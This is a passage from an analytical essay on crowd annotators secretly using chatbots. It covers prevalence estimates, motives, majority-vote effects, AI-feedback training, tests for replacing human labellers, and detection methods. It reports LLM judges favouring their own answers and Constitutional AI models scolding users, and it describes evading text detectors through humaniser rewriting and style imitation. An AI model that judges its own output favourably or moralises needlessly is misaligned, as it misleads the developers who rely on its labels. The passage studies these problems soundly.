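One of the documents Cox obtained mentions projects with more than 10,000 contractors. Suppose a vendor correctly dismissed 100 people for using models on a project with 10,000. If it catches half of those who use models, 200 people used them, or 2%. If it catches one in twenty, 2,000 people did, or 20%. A rise in dismissals could mean that more people are using models or that the vendor has got better at catching them.

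Scale AI's own spreadsheets labelled some contractors as cheats and listed others as wrongly banned, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. The company's "spam" label also covered gibberish and errors that people could produce without help, so an unknown share of those 800 spammers may never have used a chatbot.

A vendor could measure how often annotators pass their work to models by taking a random sample of finished tasks and checking how each was produced, using screen recordings or the monitoring software that some vendors already require. Mercor and its competitors may well have done this privately, but they have little reason to publish the results because they sell human expertise.

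### Is low pay the reason?

Low pay is easiest to blame at Scale AI. An opinion piece on Casilli's website, *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, argues that the company promised experts, then hired people in bulk without proper vetting and deliberately gave them tasks that didn't match their skills to justify low pay. But Scale AI's former staff say it also paid for nonsense and couldn't keep out people it had banned. Annotators who expect to be paid for spam have a reason to submit it at almost any rate of pay.

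Xu and Malkin's results count against pay as the main cause. Mechanical Turk workers and Prolific participants got the same $15 an hour for the same survey, yet suspected use of models was about ten times higher on Mechanical Turk. The pay for this job can't explain that gap. Differences in who uses each site and how likely they are to lose their accounts seem more promising explanations.

People on better-paid projects use models too. The retail specialist who used Copilot and ChatGPT at Mercor was working as an expert. Lawyers and investment bankers also work on the platform, according to Bianet. The published accounts don't give her hourly rate or that of the contractor who lost their job on an OpenAI project. They show that some experts use models, but not whether experts do so less often than people earning $15 an hour.

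None of these studies varied pay to see whether model use changed. A simple experiment would be to offer the same summarising task at $5, $15 and $40 an hour and compare the classifier's estimates of model use at each rate. Until someone runs it, claims about the effect of pay rest largely on inference.

How annotators are paid probably matters too. In the second Prolific experiment, people who admitted using a model finished in 22% less time than those who didn't. Anyone paid by the task who works that much faster earns 28% more per hour, whether a task pays $1 or $10, so a higher price per task makes the shortcut worth more money. Fear of losing a better-paid job could offset this, but that depends on the vendor catching people who use models.

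#### Time limits

Annotators paid by the hour gain less from finishing early, but they may need a chatbot to finish within the time limit. The retail specialist turned to chatbots after her time per task fell by more than half. Chris, another Mercor worker, responded to similar time pressure by switching off the tracking software and working unpaid. If both accounts are accurate, the time limits caused the problem, but the two workers dealt with it differently.

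The only experimental evidence here is about task length. Xu and Malkin gave another 50 people on Prolific a ten-minute version of their survey, at the same hourly pay, and suspected one of them (2%) of using a model. The difference from the shorter survey could easily be chance. The result is weak evidence about deadlines, because the researchers paid for the extra time. It is also weak evidence about a rubric that takes hours, because the survey took only ten minutes.

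#### Boredom and effort

The OpenAI contractor who lost their job told Cox they had "needed a little boost" and "felt no joy in the work". This is one person's explanation after a dismissal, but it is plausible, and money isn't part of it.

People may also want to save effort more than time. In Xu and Malkin's data, suspected model users took a median of about ten minutes to complete the survey, compared with about six for everyone else, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. In an experiment with 410 annotators, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* found that seeing a model's suggested labels made people more confident but not faster. An annotator who is unsure what the client wants might value that reassurance even if it saves no time.

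People who can't use a chatbot don't necessarily make an effort. Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for another 51 people on Mechanical Turk and estimated that at least 27.5% may still have used a model. They also found that 29% of the responses were of very low quality, such as "yes" to an open question or "traffic jam" to a question about data policies.

#### Language and unclear instructions

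In the Prolific survey that Zulkey describes, the most common reason for using AI was needing help expressing thoughts. Many users also said they used it when the instructions were unclear. Xu and Malkin cite interviews with 17 online study participants who used models to polish their answers, not to create them. Rilla, Werner and colleagues mention translation as another innocent reason.

All of these apply to commercial annotation. The former queue manager at Scale AI said that the people on its projects often weren't native English speakers, and annotators at several vendors complain of vague guidelines. Some vendors also forbid even light help. According to one of the documents Cox obtained, people who review others' work for OpenAI may not use Grammarly or AI translation. A count of rule-breakers on such a project would include people who wrote their own feedback and then used Grammarly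 to correct it.

Paying these annotators more wouldn't improve their English or make the task clearer to them. A vendor could instead spend the money on clearer instructions or on hiring people who write fluently in the language the client needs.

#### Habit

Habit is one of the best-supported predictors of whether annotators use models. In the second Prolific experiment, people who often used ChatGPT in daily life were about 19 percentage points more likely to use a model for the task. Younger people were also slightly more likely to do so, by roughly two percentage points for every ten years of age. Knowing that researchers were studying model use made no significant difference.

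This is a correlation, and people who dislike writing may both use ChatGPT more and be more tempted to use it at work. But if habit is a cause, undisclosed use could grow as chatbots become more common, even if pay and conditions improve.

Some people avoid using models for their work because they think it is wrong. In the survey Zulkey describes, those who never used models often said that using them would be cheating or would harm the research. AI companies and their vendors may weaken this reluctance by sending mixed signals about AI use. GlobalLogic's managers reportedly encouraged annotators to consult Gemini. Mercor forbids its annotators to use AI in their work, but according to 凤凰网, it had an AI called Melvin interview Katya before hiring her.

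## What changes when a model supplies the label

An annotator who hands a task to a chatbot may deliver better work than they would have produced alone. That possibility counts against the fourth premise of the charge, that labels from models serve the purpose worse than the human labels they replace. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* reports that, in the Prolific experiments, the summaries classed as model-written kept 40.1% of the medical abstracts' key terms, while the human ones kept 31.2%. The researchers treat this share as a sign of quality because it closely followed human ratings in the 2019 study that first used the task. But a summary can keep every key term and still misstate the finding, so the measure doesn't test accuracy.

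The model-written summaries were also more alike. On the researchers' measure of how closely different annotators' answers resemble each other, they scored 45.6%, against 27.1% for the human summaries. Part of this gap may come from the method, because a classifier trained to recognise ChatGPT's style will pick out texts that share it.

The model's summaries would be better for a developer who needs one good summary of each abstract, but a developer who wants demonstrations in many different voices would lose some of that variety. Reading any single summary wouldn't reveal the loss. The 2019 study was meant to measure what gets lost when people retell medical findings, and a chatbot's summaries can't be used to measure that, however good they are.

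Directly asking workers not to use models also lowered the share of key terms they kept in their summaries by 5.8%. The result was similar among summaries that the classifier attributed to people. The researchers suspect that the request made workers wary of copying useful phrases from the abstract.

### Counting one model as several people

Similarity does more damage when a buyer collects several labels for each item and keeps the majority verdict. Suppose three people check whether a chatbot's answer contains a false claim, and each is wrong 25% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong whenever at least two of them are:

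chance that the majority is wrong = 3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ = 15.6%

Any two of these people agree 62.5% of the time, because they are both right on 56.25% of items and both wrong on 6.25%.

Now suppose two of the three paste the question into the same chatbot, which is wrong only 20% of the time. They always outvote the third person, so the majority is wrong 20% of the time. Average agreement between pairs still rises, to 76.7%, because the two copied labels always match and each matches the third person's label 65% of the time.

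| Where the three labels come from | Average error per label | Average agreement between pairs | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 25% | 62.5% | 15.6% |
| Two people, one chatbot | 23.3% | 64.2% | 13.8% |
| One person, two copies of the chatbot's answer | 21.7% | 76.7% | 20% |
| Three copies of the chatbot's answer | 20% | 100% | 20% |

Each copied label is more accurate, on average, than the human label it replaced. The first copy makes the majority verdict more accurate, but the next makes it less accurate because it adds no information and replaces an independent human label. A buyer who judged batches by how often their labels agree would rank them in the wrong order and might pay a bonus for the worst ones.

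With these numbers, two copies of the chatbot's answer do better than a vote of three independent people only if the chatbot is wrong less than 15.6% of the time. Real people's mistakes overlap too, for example when they all misread an unclear instruction, so 15.6% is a best-case error rate for the human vote.

When annotators are asked for their opinions, copying a chatbot's answers can change the result even though no label is wrong. Suppose the public splits evenly on whether a song lyric is offensive, and a third of annotators submit the verdict of a chatbot that always answers that it isn't. Only 33% of the labels will then be "offensive", and the developer would wrongly conclude that most people don't find the lyric offensive. The paper on the Prolific experiments cites work that found a lean in real models, whose answers to multiple-choice questions were closer to the opinions of liberal,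 wealthy people and favoured environmental causes.

### How AI feedback works

When developers openly take labels from a model, a single model may label every item. The best-known early method is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic used to replace human labels about harm. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) began with a model trained on human feedback to be helpful but not to avoid harm. They gave it 182,831 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. People wrote 42,496 of these, and a model wrote the rest.

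After the model answered, the team told it to criticise its answer according to a written principle, then rewrite the answer. They drew the principle at random each time from a "constitution" of 16 principles about harm. They collected four rewrites for each prompt and trained a fresh model on them, together with ordinary helpful answers.

This new model then wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model received the conversation, both answers and a principle, such as choosing what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The team recorded the probability the feedback model gave each answer. A label could therefore record a 70% preference for answer A, where a human label would have recorded only A. The team mixed the 182,831 resulting comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, trained a reward model on both and continued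 as in RLHF. People still supplied the principles and every label about helpfulness.

Crowd workers judged the final model less harmful than models trained on human labels about harm, and it lost little helpfulness. But the models trained on human labels did worse partly because Anthropic had changed its criteria. When it collected those labels, it asked only which answer was less harmful, and annotators often rewarded flat refusals. By the time of the test, it was telling crowd workers to prefer answers that explained their objections. AI feedback makes such changes easier, because a developer can rewrite a principle and relabel everything without hiring anyone.

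The method had its own faults. Models trained for too long scolded users or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, it put almost all the probability on one answer in nearly every comparison, and the trained model gave more extreme answers. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% worked better.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) more directly compared training on AI feedback with training on human feedback. Human evaluators compared each trained model's output with that of the starting model. They preferred the trained model's summaries 71% of the time after AI feedback and 73% after human feedback. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. Evaluators rated 88% of replies harmless after AI feedback, 76% after human feedback and 64% for the starting model. Combining the two kinds of label brought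 no improvement over human labels alone.

AI feedback has since become routine. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as a way to complement or replace human labels where these are scarce, expensive or inconsistent. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) repeats the common summary that human feedback is "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback is "low-noise, high-bias". Noise here means random errors, which partly cancel out over many labels, while bias means errors in a consistent direction, which don't. Human feedback can also be biased, because people's misreadings and tastes can lean one way. The paper also mentions work in which AI feedback made a model less harmful but sometimes less correct, and which recommends using both kinds of feedback.

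### Accuracy from task to task

Results of early comparisons depended heavily on which people the model was compared with. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) cites one study in which ChatGPT-3.5 beat crowd workers but not trained annotators, and another in which ChatGPT-4 beat both. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects published error rates for preference labels. In its figures for MT-Bench, where the task is to choose the better of two chatbot conversations, crowd workers' choices differed from the reference 19% to 37% of the time, and models' choices 15% to 34% of the time.

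Human labels are a doubtful standard when careful people disagree. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, therefore compared all the labellers, both models and people, with one another. They took a yes-or-no labelling task from each of 14 political science papers, such as deciding whether a text concerns taxes or gun control. Thirteen models and three doctoral students labelled 100 texts for each task under the same written instructions. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

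In the seven tasks where the students agreed most, their agreement averaged 0.61, and all but the oldest model agreed with them at 0.47 to 0.64. In the other seven, the students agreed with each other at only 0.28, and the same models agreed with them at 0.29 to 0.44. Models and people also had trouble with the same texts. When the researchers rewrote one vague set of instructions, agreement among the students rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached 0.54 to 0.64.

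The researchers also hired 165 crowd workers, who labelled 20 texts each with copying and pasting disabled. In both groups of tasks, these workers agreed with the students less than the models did. This is close to the comparison the fourth premise needs, between a model and the paid annotator it might replace. On such tasks, a crowd worker who secretly used a recent model would probably have submitted labels closer to those of a careful reader. The study may favour the models somewhat, though, because the three students wrote the paper and had no training or practice in the tasks, and GPT-5.5 helped to draft the instructions that everyone followed.

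The results vary much more across a wider range of tasks. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. It replaced one of three human labels for each item with the model's label and measured whether agreement within the group rose or fell. The table gives some results for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, again using Krippendorff's alpha.

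| Task | Three people | Two people and the model |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment in restaurant reviews | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Quality of summaries | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Moral judgements | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Which chatbot answer is better | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Safety of conversations | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Persuasiveness | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Loneliness | 0.90 | 0.57 |

On the loneliness dataset, people agreed with each other almost perfectly, but the model often contradicted them. All the models were acceptable substitutes for people on restaurant reviews, but none were on loneliness or persuasiveness. A buyer couldn't have predicted these differences from how well people agreed with each other.

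Results on specialised work are just as uneven. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a model labelled evaluative language more accurately than linguists in training and about as well as a senior researcher. But an interdisciplinary team had to design the process carefully to get that result, and the texts were in English, which was not the native language of any of the human annotators. *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026) found that the best model still did worse than trained people, with agreement of 0.794 between model and human, compared with 0.872 between humans.

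These figures may overstate the quality of labels from undisclosed model use. Researchers give the model the full instructions and often try several versions of the prompt. In the study by Omar and colleagues, models were acceptable substitutes in 35% of cases with one standard prompting method and in 47% with the best method for each case. An annotator who pastes two answers into a free chatbot and asks which is better, without the client's 30-page guide, will probably get worse results than the published ones, though they may still be better than random clicks if the annotator would otherwise have clicked at random.

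### Testing a model before it replaces people

A buyer who wants to use a model openly can check in advance whether it is good enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items.

Suppose three crowd workers have each labelled the same 100 items. The buyer sets one worker aside and checks, for each item, whether that worker or the model comes closer to the other two. A tie counts for both. Say the model does at least as well as the worker on 85 items, and the worker does at least as well as the model on 80. Because human labels cost more, the test then subtracts an allowance from the worker's score. The suggested allowance for crowd workers is 10 percentage points, so the model's 85% only has to beat 70%, by more than chance could easily explain. The buyer repeats this for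 each worker, and the model passes if it beats at least half of them.

The suggested allowance is 15 points for skilled annotators and 20 for experts. A model can therefore replace an expert even if it agrees with the other experts somewhat less often than that expert did. That may be sensible when an expert costs $150 an hour, but a hospital that wants correct medicine doses should set a smaller allowance.

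At least one of the six models, with some form of prompting, passed the test on nine of the ten datasets. The exception was MT-Bench, the dataset closest to ordinary preference labelling. GPT-4o matched the majority there 68% of the time, while pairs of human experts agreed 66% of the time, so its failure doesn't show that it was worse than the experts. When people disagree this much, a small sample is seldom enough to prove that a model is as good as they are.

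A model can also pass on one part of a task and fail on another. For pictures of skin lesions, every model tested passed on questions about colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. When judging advice that chatbots gave to queer teenagers, all the models passed on whether it was sensitive, but none passed on four of the other nine aspects. Calderon and colleagues observe that the difficult aspects often required more emotional intelligence or understanding of context. A buyer who tested only the overall score might have let a model label all ten aspects.

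The newer test by Omar and colleagues uses the swapping method described above, so the same people needn't label every item. That suits commercial annotation, where hundreds of people may each label a few. By default, the model's label may increase disagreement by no more than a tenth. If three people agree at 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so agreement has to stay above 0.56 after the swap. About 100 items are often enough. One dataset of simple images had an answer key, so the test itself could be checked. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

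Both tests reward a model for matching what annotators have in common. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for choices between categories, a model that always gives the majority's answer would get a perfect score on their measure. That is roughly what a buyer wants for the medicine dose, but it would erase the views of the minority who find a song lyric offensive. Omar and colleagues suggest testing the model separately within each group of annotators whose views matter, or rejecting a model that makes the labels agree too much. Neither test can detect a mistake that the model and the annotators both make.

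Undisclosed model use could invalidate these tests, which depend on the human labels coming from humans. If two of the three crowd workers had secretly used the model being tested, its labels would closely match theirs, and the developer could wrongly conclude that the model is an excellent replacement for people. A developer should therefore run the comparison with annotators it can supervise, even if that makes labeling 100 items expensive.

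### Dividing the work between people and models

Many buyers needn't choose one or the other for a whole project. Nakamura and colleagues recommend labelling each text with several models and sending people the texts on which the models disagree. They measure disagreement as:

disagreement = 2 × p × (1 − p)

where p is the share of models that answer yes. It is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. In the seven tasks where the students agreed most, average disagreement among the 13 models was 0.075 for texts on which the students were unanimous and 0.250 for texts that divided them. The models' disagreement was therefore a useful guide to where human attention would help, either to settle the label or to repair the instructions.

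The weakness of this plan is that models can agree on a wrong answer. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) points out that different models' training texts overlap, so the models may share a bias. A buyer who sends people only the disputed items would never discover that bias. Nakamura and colleagues also have people label a small random sample at the start. Adding more random items throughout the project would be prudent.

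The Chinese company Skywork AI divided the labelling for its reward models between people and models in a more elaborate way. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explains that people first labelled a set of answer pairs under strict rules. The team trained a reward model on labels from other models and tested it on the human labels. For each pair where it predicted the wrong winner, the team searched a large pool for up to eight similar pairs. A group of models judged these new pairs, using similar pairs that people had already labelled as examples, and the team combined their verdicts. After eight rounds, models and reward models sorted the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human help.

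The team also compared three ways of having people label. The starting reward model scored 71.0 on average across a set of benchmarks.

| What annotators had to work with | Reward model's score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, plus model-written notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full procedure, with search engines and AI models | 74.2 | 3.2 |

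The full procedure required annotators to check facts with a search engine and to tell a model to run any code. They could consult leading chatbots, but they were responsible for the final choice and the rules strictly prohibited leaving it to a chatbot. In a related comparison, filtering the data with models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3.

The gain of 0.4 from unaided labels may not be real, because the annotators labelled a different set of pairs in each condition, and reward models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points before anyone had labelled the pairs. The gain of 3.2 is much larger than that difference, but the full procedure combined search, AI tools and detailed rules, so we can't tell how much the AI tools contributed. Several of the benchmarks also reward correct answers in mathematics, coding and factual knowledge,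 where looking things up helps most. The team suggests that the models it used as judges may have been too weak, so a stronger model might do better alone today.

This result weakens the case for a blanket ban on AI tools. An annotator who has 15 minutes to check a 500-word answer would probably produce a better label with a search engine and a chatbot. But the result doesn't justify pasting the question into a chatbot and submitting its reply, because Skywork prohibited that and the models working alone added almost nothing.

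### Models' preference for their own answers

A model that compares answers may have written one of them. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers without being told which model wrote each one. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba (Qwen).

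A model might rank its own answer first simply because it is the best. To allow for this, the researchers took one answer at a time and compared the judges:

self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own author

If a model ranks its own answer 3rd and the other judges rank it 4.5th on average, its self-preference is 1.5 places. The average self-preference was 1.22 places, and all eight models favoured their own answers, including those whose answers the panel ranked low. Leaving out the scoring criteria didn't remove the effect, and labelling each answer with the model that wrote it reduced the effect by only about a tenth of a place. Self-preference was smaller in simulated conversations with patients, between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

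Rubrics reduce a model's bias toward its own answers but don't eliminate it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) examined HealthBench, where a model checks medical answers against written criteria. One small Gemma model overrated itself by nearly 11 points, and Gemma models tended to overrate each other, while Llama models showed no strong preference for their own family. The effect was smaller for criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that judge text and images together, including signs that Qwen-based models favoured one another.

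Some researchers doubt that models favour an answer because it is theirs. A model that gets a question wrong will often approve a wrong answer, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, compared models' votes on their own answers with their votes on another model's. Only 51% of the earlier examples of self-preference remained statistically significant, though these made up 89.6% of the total effect. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers and found that much of the stronger models' self-preference was justified. Harmful self-preference persisted mainly where the judge had got the question wrong, and longer reasoning before the verdict reduced it.

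This objection still partly applies to the study of medical questions. Holding the answer fixed removes differences in quality, but a model that has learned a mistaken claim will both write it and reward it. The cause matters less to someone buying labels, because the errors go in the same direction whether the model recognises its own style or shares the answer's mistake, and a reward model can learn them.

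How much a model's preference for its own writing affects preference labels depends on who wrote the two answers. If both came from the same model, the labelling model has no obvious favourite, although it may miss mistakes that it would make itself. If a developer is comparing its own chatbot with a competitor's, the preference could decide the label. Annotators rarely know which model they are rating, so they can't avoid using the same one to help them. Managers at GlobalLogic reportedly told annotators who were rating Google's AI products to ask Gemini. Gemini could then approve its own wrong claim, and Google would receive that approval as a human judgement.

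### What disclosure changes

The opinion article *Crowdsourcing or AI-Sourcing?* asks whether buyers need to know that an annotator used a model, or whether only the quality of the label matters. Buyers who take a majority vote probably do need to know, even if the label would be identical either way. If they learn that two of the three labels came from one chatbot, they can count those two as a single vote and pay another person to label the item. With the error rates used earlier, this lowers the majority's error rate from 20% to 13.8%.

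Disclosure also lets the buyer measure the model's mistakes. If the model gets 20 of 100 reliably labelled items wrong, its true error rate on similar items is probably between about 13% and 29%. The buyer can look at which items it got wrong, change its instructions, avoid using it for tasks it does badly and repeat the check when a new version comes out. If annotators use chatbots without disclosing it, the buyer would learn little about one annotator's work by checking another's, because they may use different chatbots.

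The buyer can also choose which model acts as the judge. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* recommends reserving one model, or one family of models, for judging, so that it never assesses its own output.

Openness doesn't make the labels any better. A developer that labels a million items with one badly chosen model will spread that model's systematic errors further than a few hundred annotators could by cheating. The developer can detect these errors, but only if it pays for reliable human labels and checks the model's labels against them.

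Annotators need to be able to admit using AI without losing their jobs. Otherwise they will keep quiet, even where a chatbot helped them catch an error. *Crowdsourcing or AI-Sourcing?* argues that bans on AI tools are likely to be unenforceable and that platforms should build the tools into suitable tasks, train people to use them and be open about it. Instead of a ban, a vendor could ask which tool the annotator used and whether they had formed their own view before seeing its answer, because approval given after seeing a model's suggestion is weaker evidence than an independent label.

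The article predicts that people will move from producing labels to auditing those that models produce. It warns that auditing can look like an easy yes-or-no job but takes a long time, and that platforms will have to reconsider how they pay for it. If a vendor pays for only ten seconds per item because the annotator just has to click "correct", many annotators will click it without checking the label.

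## Whether checks catch model-made and careless labels

Vendors check annotators' work before they sell it, and developers often check it again. The fifth premise of the charge, that these checks don't remove the damage, is only partly right. Vendors can catch random clicking and plain chatbot prose fairly well. They have much more trouble with disguised chatbot prose, and they have almost nothing to examine in a single click. The evidence comes mainly from academic tests, a survey of researchers and leaked instructions.

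### Timing, typing and pasting

In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 28 of the 44 researchers who had seen participants use models counted unusually fast work as a sign of model use. An annotator who compares two 500-word answers in 20 seconds hasn't read them, and a buyer can reject that label without knowing whether it came from a chatbot.

Speed is a weaker sign of model use itself. In the second Prolific experiment, people who admitted using a model finished 22% sooner than the rest, which is probably less than the usual gap between a quick reader and a slow one. The people Xu and Malkin suspected of using models took longer than everyone else. An annotator paid by the hour can also paste in a chatbot's answer and wait before submitting it.

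Typing records can show that 200 words were entered all at once, but not whether a chatbot wrote them. They also fail to catch annotators who retype a chatbot's reply. Blocking copying and asking people to avoid models both reduce model use but don't eliminate it.

Leftover formatting is a clearer sign. Fourteen of the 44 researchers had noticed markup in answers, such as the asterisks that chatbots put around words to make them bold. But an annotator can delete the asterisks in seconds, so checking for them catches only people who don't reread what they paste.

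### Text detectors

A detector gives each text a score and flags it as machine-written if the score is above a chosen threshold. With a higher threshold, it wrongly flags fewer human texts but misses more machine-written ones. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four detectors on 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020, and on matching passages from four language models. The passages ranged from short restaurant reviews to extracts from novels. The table gives the lowest and highest error rates across the kinds of text and, for misses, across the four models.

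| Detector | Human text wrongly flagged | Model-written text missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0–0.8% | 0–2% |
| Originality.ai | 0–2.2% | 0–4.5% |
| GPTZero | 0–2.4% | 0–7% |
| RoBERTa (open-source) | 31–78% | 0.5–51% |

The open-source detector was trained on output from GPT-2, a much older model, which may explain its poor results. The three commercial products did far better, but the test overstated how well all the detectors would work in practice. For each detector and kind of text, Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold that worked best on the same passages they used in the test. A vendor can't do that because it doesn't know which submissions came from a model.

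GPTZero and Originality.ai were unsuitable for passages under 50 words and could miss machine text that "humaniser" software had rewritten to sound human. Pangram did better on both short passages and rewritten text. These weaknesses matter for annotation, where feedback is often a sentence or two. The retail specialist at Mercor had also asked a chatbot to make her text sound more human.

In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI ran a newer test of three AI-text detectors on passages of about 500 words. GPTZero and Pangram flagged none of the 495 human passages, while Originality.ai flagged 19. When models wrote from a simple request, all three detectors caught at least 99% of the passages. Epoch AI then showed the models five passages by a particular author and asked them to imitate the style. Pangram missed 10% of these imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. The detectors missed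 about a quarter of the imitations of scientific writing. An annotator could try the same method by giving a model samples of their own past work.

Companies disagree about whether to use these tools. Scale AI advised supervisors on its Google project to vet entries with ZeroGPT, according to Landymore. Neither study tested ZeroGPT, which is a different product from GPTZero. A document for reviewers on OpenAI projects, which Cox obtained, forbids GPTZero and every other detector because "They are not reliable."

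That judgement of GPTZero is too harsh for 500 words of undisguised prose, but more reasonable for short comments and for text that an annotator has edited. Jabarian and Imas also point out that today's detectors can't show how someone used a model. The annotator may have had it write everything, rephrase a draft or correct the grammar, and a buyer may object to only some of these uses.

### When many flags are wrong

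Even a good detector will often accuse honest people if few annotators cheat. Suppose a detector catches 90% of model-made work and wrongly flags 5% of human work. If m is the share of work that is model-made, then:

share of flags that are right = 0.9 × m ÷ (0.9 × m + 0.05 × (1 − m))

The table shows what happens when a vendor runs this detector on 10,000 tasks.

| | 30% model-made | 5% model-made |
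|---|---|---|
| Model-made tasks flagged | 2,700 | 450 |
| Human tasks flagged | 350 | 475 |
| Share of flags that are right | 89% | 49% |
| Model-made share of the unflagged tasks | 4.3% | 0.6% |

When only 5% of the work is model-made, just over half the flags fall on honest work, because there is so much more honest work to flag by mistake. Estimates of model use range from under 10% to over 80%, so a vendor can't easily tell how likely a flag is to be right.

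The same detector can be accurate enough for cleaning data but not for deciding whom to dismiss. A vendor that only discards the flagged tasks loses 475 good ones but reduces the model-made share from 5% to 0.6%. If it dismisses someone for every flag, it punishes people for those 475 tasks, which they did honestly. Discarding tasks also has a drawback, because it removes more work from people who happen to write like a chatbot.

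Of the 44 researchers in the survey who found model use, 25 excluded the suspect answers, 17 blocked the worker, 12 kept the answers with a label and 6 included them without any special treatment. Velutharambath and colleagues recommend running the analysis with and without the suspect answers to see whether the result changes.

Leaked spreadsheets from Scale AI show that the company banned some people by mistake. According to TechRepublic, Business Insider found the files in June 2025, when anyone with the link could open them. Business Insider counted nearly 1,000 names on the list of mistaken bans.

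This number doesn't give an error rate. If Scale AI had banned 2,000 people, half the bans would have been wrong, but if it had banned 50,000, only 2% would have been. The list also contains only the mistakes that the company noticed, and the reports don't explain what led to each ban. Some of its checks were broad enough to exclude many honest people. According to Landymore, memos called for rejecting or removing contributors from whole countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. Spammers could get around this by disguising their location, while honest annotators in those countries lost their work.

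### Human reviewers

The document for reviewers on OpenAI projects tells them to "Judge the overall pattern, not one clue." Reviewers look for repeated words, punctuation typical of chatbots and very quick work. The advice makes statistical sense. Suppose a clue appears in 5% of an honest annotator's tasks. The chance that it appears at least once in 40 tasks is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%, so a vendor that acted on a single clue would dismiss most honest annotators. The chance that it appears in eight or more of the 40 is less than one in 1,000. If the same clue appears in 90% of model-made tasks, somebody who uses a chatbot for half their work will show it in about 19 of the 40.

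This calculation assumes that the false alarms are independent. An honest annotator who likes dashes and formal phrases will show the same clues in task after task, which will look like strong evidence of AI use. To allow for this, a reviewer would need to compare the tasks with work the annotator certainly wrote alone, perhaps from a supervised test.

Reviewers may still be good at recognising AI-made work. Jabarian and Imas cite research in which people who knew AI well could recognise its writing, although reading everything would take too long for most buyers. One contractor told Cox that people often post an example on Slack and ask whether it is AI, and "Usually the answer is yes." Colleagues therefore tend to share the suspicion, but they seldom learn how the annotator produced the text, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right.

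The document also forbids reviewers from telling annotators why they suspect AI use, in case this helps annotators hide it. That is a sensible precaution against cheating, but an honest annotator can't answer an accusation without knowing the reasons for it.

Another kind of evidence is high similarity between different workers' answers, which 14 of the 44 researchers had noticed. A reviewer who sees only one annotator's work can't spot this, so vendors could show reviewers several annotators' answers to the same task side by side.

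### Hidden gold questions and agreement

Hidden gold questions are better at catching carelessness than model use. Suppose a vendor mixes 20 two-choice gold questions into an annotator's work and requires 16 correct answers. Somebody clicking at random has a 0.6% chance of passing. A careful annotator who is right 85% of the time has an 83% chance, and someone who copies a chatbot that is right 90% of the time has a 96% chance, so the vendor would be more likely to reject the careful annotator.

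For a purely factual task, the buyer may want this result, because the copied labels are more accurate. But passing the test doesn't show that a person made the judgement, and neither does passing visible gold questions, which reveal the correct answer afterwards.

A vendor could instead choose questions on which popular chatbots make known, unusual mistakes. An annotator who repeatedly makes the same mistakes has probably copied a chatbot's answers. Vendors already pay annotators to find requests that models fail, so they should have suitable questions. They would need to replace these whenever a new model stopped making those mistakes.

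Agreement between annotators is a still weaker check, because labels copied from the same chatbot raise it.

### Peer prediction

Preference labels are especially hard to check, because a bare choice between A and B contains no text for a detector or a reviewer to examine. If a careful annotator and a chatbot would make the same choice on 80% of items, only the other 20% can help tell them apart, and the buyer doesn't know which items those are.

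Evidence can still build up over many labels. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang and colleagues adapt peer prediction, which needs no answer key and scores annotators by how informative their answers are about other annotators' answers. Their version gives credit only for what annotators' answers have in common beyond what a chatbot's answers explain.

The buyer first has its own model label the items, then sorts them by the model's label. Within each group, it calculates:

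score = agreement with a colleague on the same item − agreement on mismatched items

For mismatched items, the buyer compares the annotator's answer on one item with the colleague's answer on another. The final score is an average across the groups, weighted by size.

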